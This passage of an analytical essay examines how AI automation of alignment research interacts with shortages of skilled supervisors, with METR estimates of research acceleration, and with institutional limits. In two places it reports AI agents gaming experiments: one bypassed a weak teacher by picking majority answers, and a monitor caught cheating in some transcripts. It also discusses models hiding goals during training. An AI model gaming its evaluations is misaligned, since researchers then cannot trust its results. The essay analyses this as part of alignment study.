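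These results make a shortage of skilled labour look much less serious wherever researchers can measure success easily. They are little evidence about the problems that Wentworth, Yudkowsky and Soares consider most important. For sycophancy, 98% of Claude's proposals used one technique already in the research literature. Anthropic also notes that some failures are too rare or too new for any benchmark to exist. Thousands of AI researchers could therefore study the easily measured problems very thoroughly and still neglect the most important ones.

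Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people cannot safely hand over the rest to AI. They think an AI system that could solve a problem the best human researchers can't would be capable enough to be dangerous, and that nobody would know how to check its solution. The experiments give some support to the worry about checking. In April, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. In the August study, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic caught and disqualified the April entries, but in these experiments it knew what a correct result looked like.

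### Judgement when execution is cheap

If AI systems do most of the experiments, people will matter most where the goal is unclear. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) predicted in March that AI would almost fully automate well-specified technical tasks within 6 to 12 months. Open-ended work within one technical area would follow, although mathematics might take longer than experiments on AI models. Turning a vague concern into a precise question would take longer still. AI might double researchers' speed at this, but Africa expected no larger change within 18 months. Africa expected strategic judgement, such as deciding which problems the field should work on, to be automated last.

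One worry is that an AI system might behave well in training only because it has learned to hide different goals. To test for this, researchers must first define it precisely enough to know that the test measures the right thing. AI can suggest 20 definitions, but Africa argues that someone must still recognise which one captures the original worry. Three of the five research programmes Africa considered had not yet found precise enough questions. Africa therefore recommends that funders support people with good judgement instead of paying mainly for technical execution.

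Africa found little quantitative evidence about AI's ability to formulate problems, and acknowledged that judgement might be a kind of search that AI can do well. Anthropic takes that possibility seriously and suggests that many cheap experiments could make up for weaker taste. Checking the results would then become the main difficulty. Anthropic also expects that handing well-specified problems to AI will free people for "vaguer, riskier bets", which could help with Alice's kind of problem if employers let people use the time that way.

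Faster execution helps researchers less when it takes up little of their time. If *f* is the share of time spent on execution and AI makes that part *k* times faster, the overall gain in speed is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *k*)

| Share of time spent on execution | Gain if AI makes execution 8 times faster | Gain if execution takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.3 times | 5 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
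| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they may run more experiments and think less about each. Kwa (2026), of METR, examined Anthropic's report that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa estimates that if the extra code is as good as the old code, AI coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, though some colleagues at METR disagree. One person who responded to Kwa's note said they could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people typically said that AI tools had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2.

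AI also speeds up the development of the systems that alignment researchers are trying to make safe. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration. Estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on the method, and the estimate was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

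If companies were six years from some dangerous capability, doubling their pace would get them there in three. A conceptual project that needs four years of work would have finished in time before, but would now finish a year late. If only 20% of that work is execution, even instant execution would shorten the project only to 3.2 years, which is still too long. AI could therefore make alignment researchers more productive and still leave them further behind on the hardest problems.

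AI may also make the shortage of supervisors worse. The organisations in MATS's interviews expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Senior engineers used AI tools better because they could recognise badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it. But people learn to recognise bad work partly by doing junior jobs. In the earlier example, halving the openings for juniors would cut the growth in supervisors from 25% a year to 12.5%. Each organisation might save money by using AI instead of training someone, but leave the field with fewer future research leaders.

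### Institutional limits that would remain

Cheap AI labour could reduce some gatekeepers' power. Anthropic's April experiment cost less than Manifund's average grant, and an outsider could test an unpopular idea for that amount without first finding a mentor or an employer.

This works only for ideas testable on openly available models. According to MATS, researchers outside the leading AI companies cannot study how a safety method performs in a production system. The failure of the April method on Claude Sonnet 4 shows why access to such systems matters. Companies would still decide which outsiders could run these tests, and might reserve their best AI researchers and most of their computing power for themselves.

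Someone also has to choose what the AI researchers work on. If funders and companies reward higher benchmark scores, adding more AI researchers will mostly raise those scores. A funder who wants progress on problems without a benchmark still has to support people through long periods with nothing to measure, and decide when to give up.

Independent checking may become a tighter limit as companies produce research faster. METR could say whether its conclusions about Anthropic depended on confidential information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic reasonably wanted to avoid helping competitors, but the redactions mean outside researchers cannot fully check METR's reasoning. Anthropic would still control the data even if there were more evaluators or METR had more AI assistance.

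A company must also be willing to use what researchers discover. In its August study, Anthropic rejected any method that reduced a model's general abilities. That was a sensible rule for finding improvements a company would readily adopt, but it excluded methods that make a model safer but less useful. If aligning a much more capable system requires making it less useful or delaying its release for a long time, a company's managers or a government will have to agree to that, however many able researchers recommend it.
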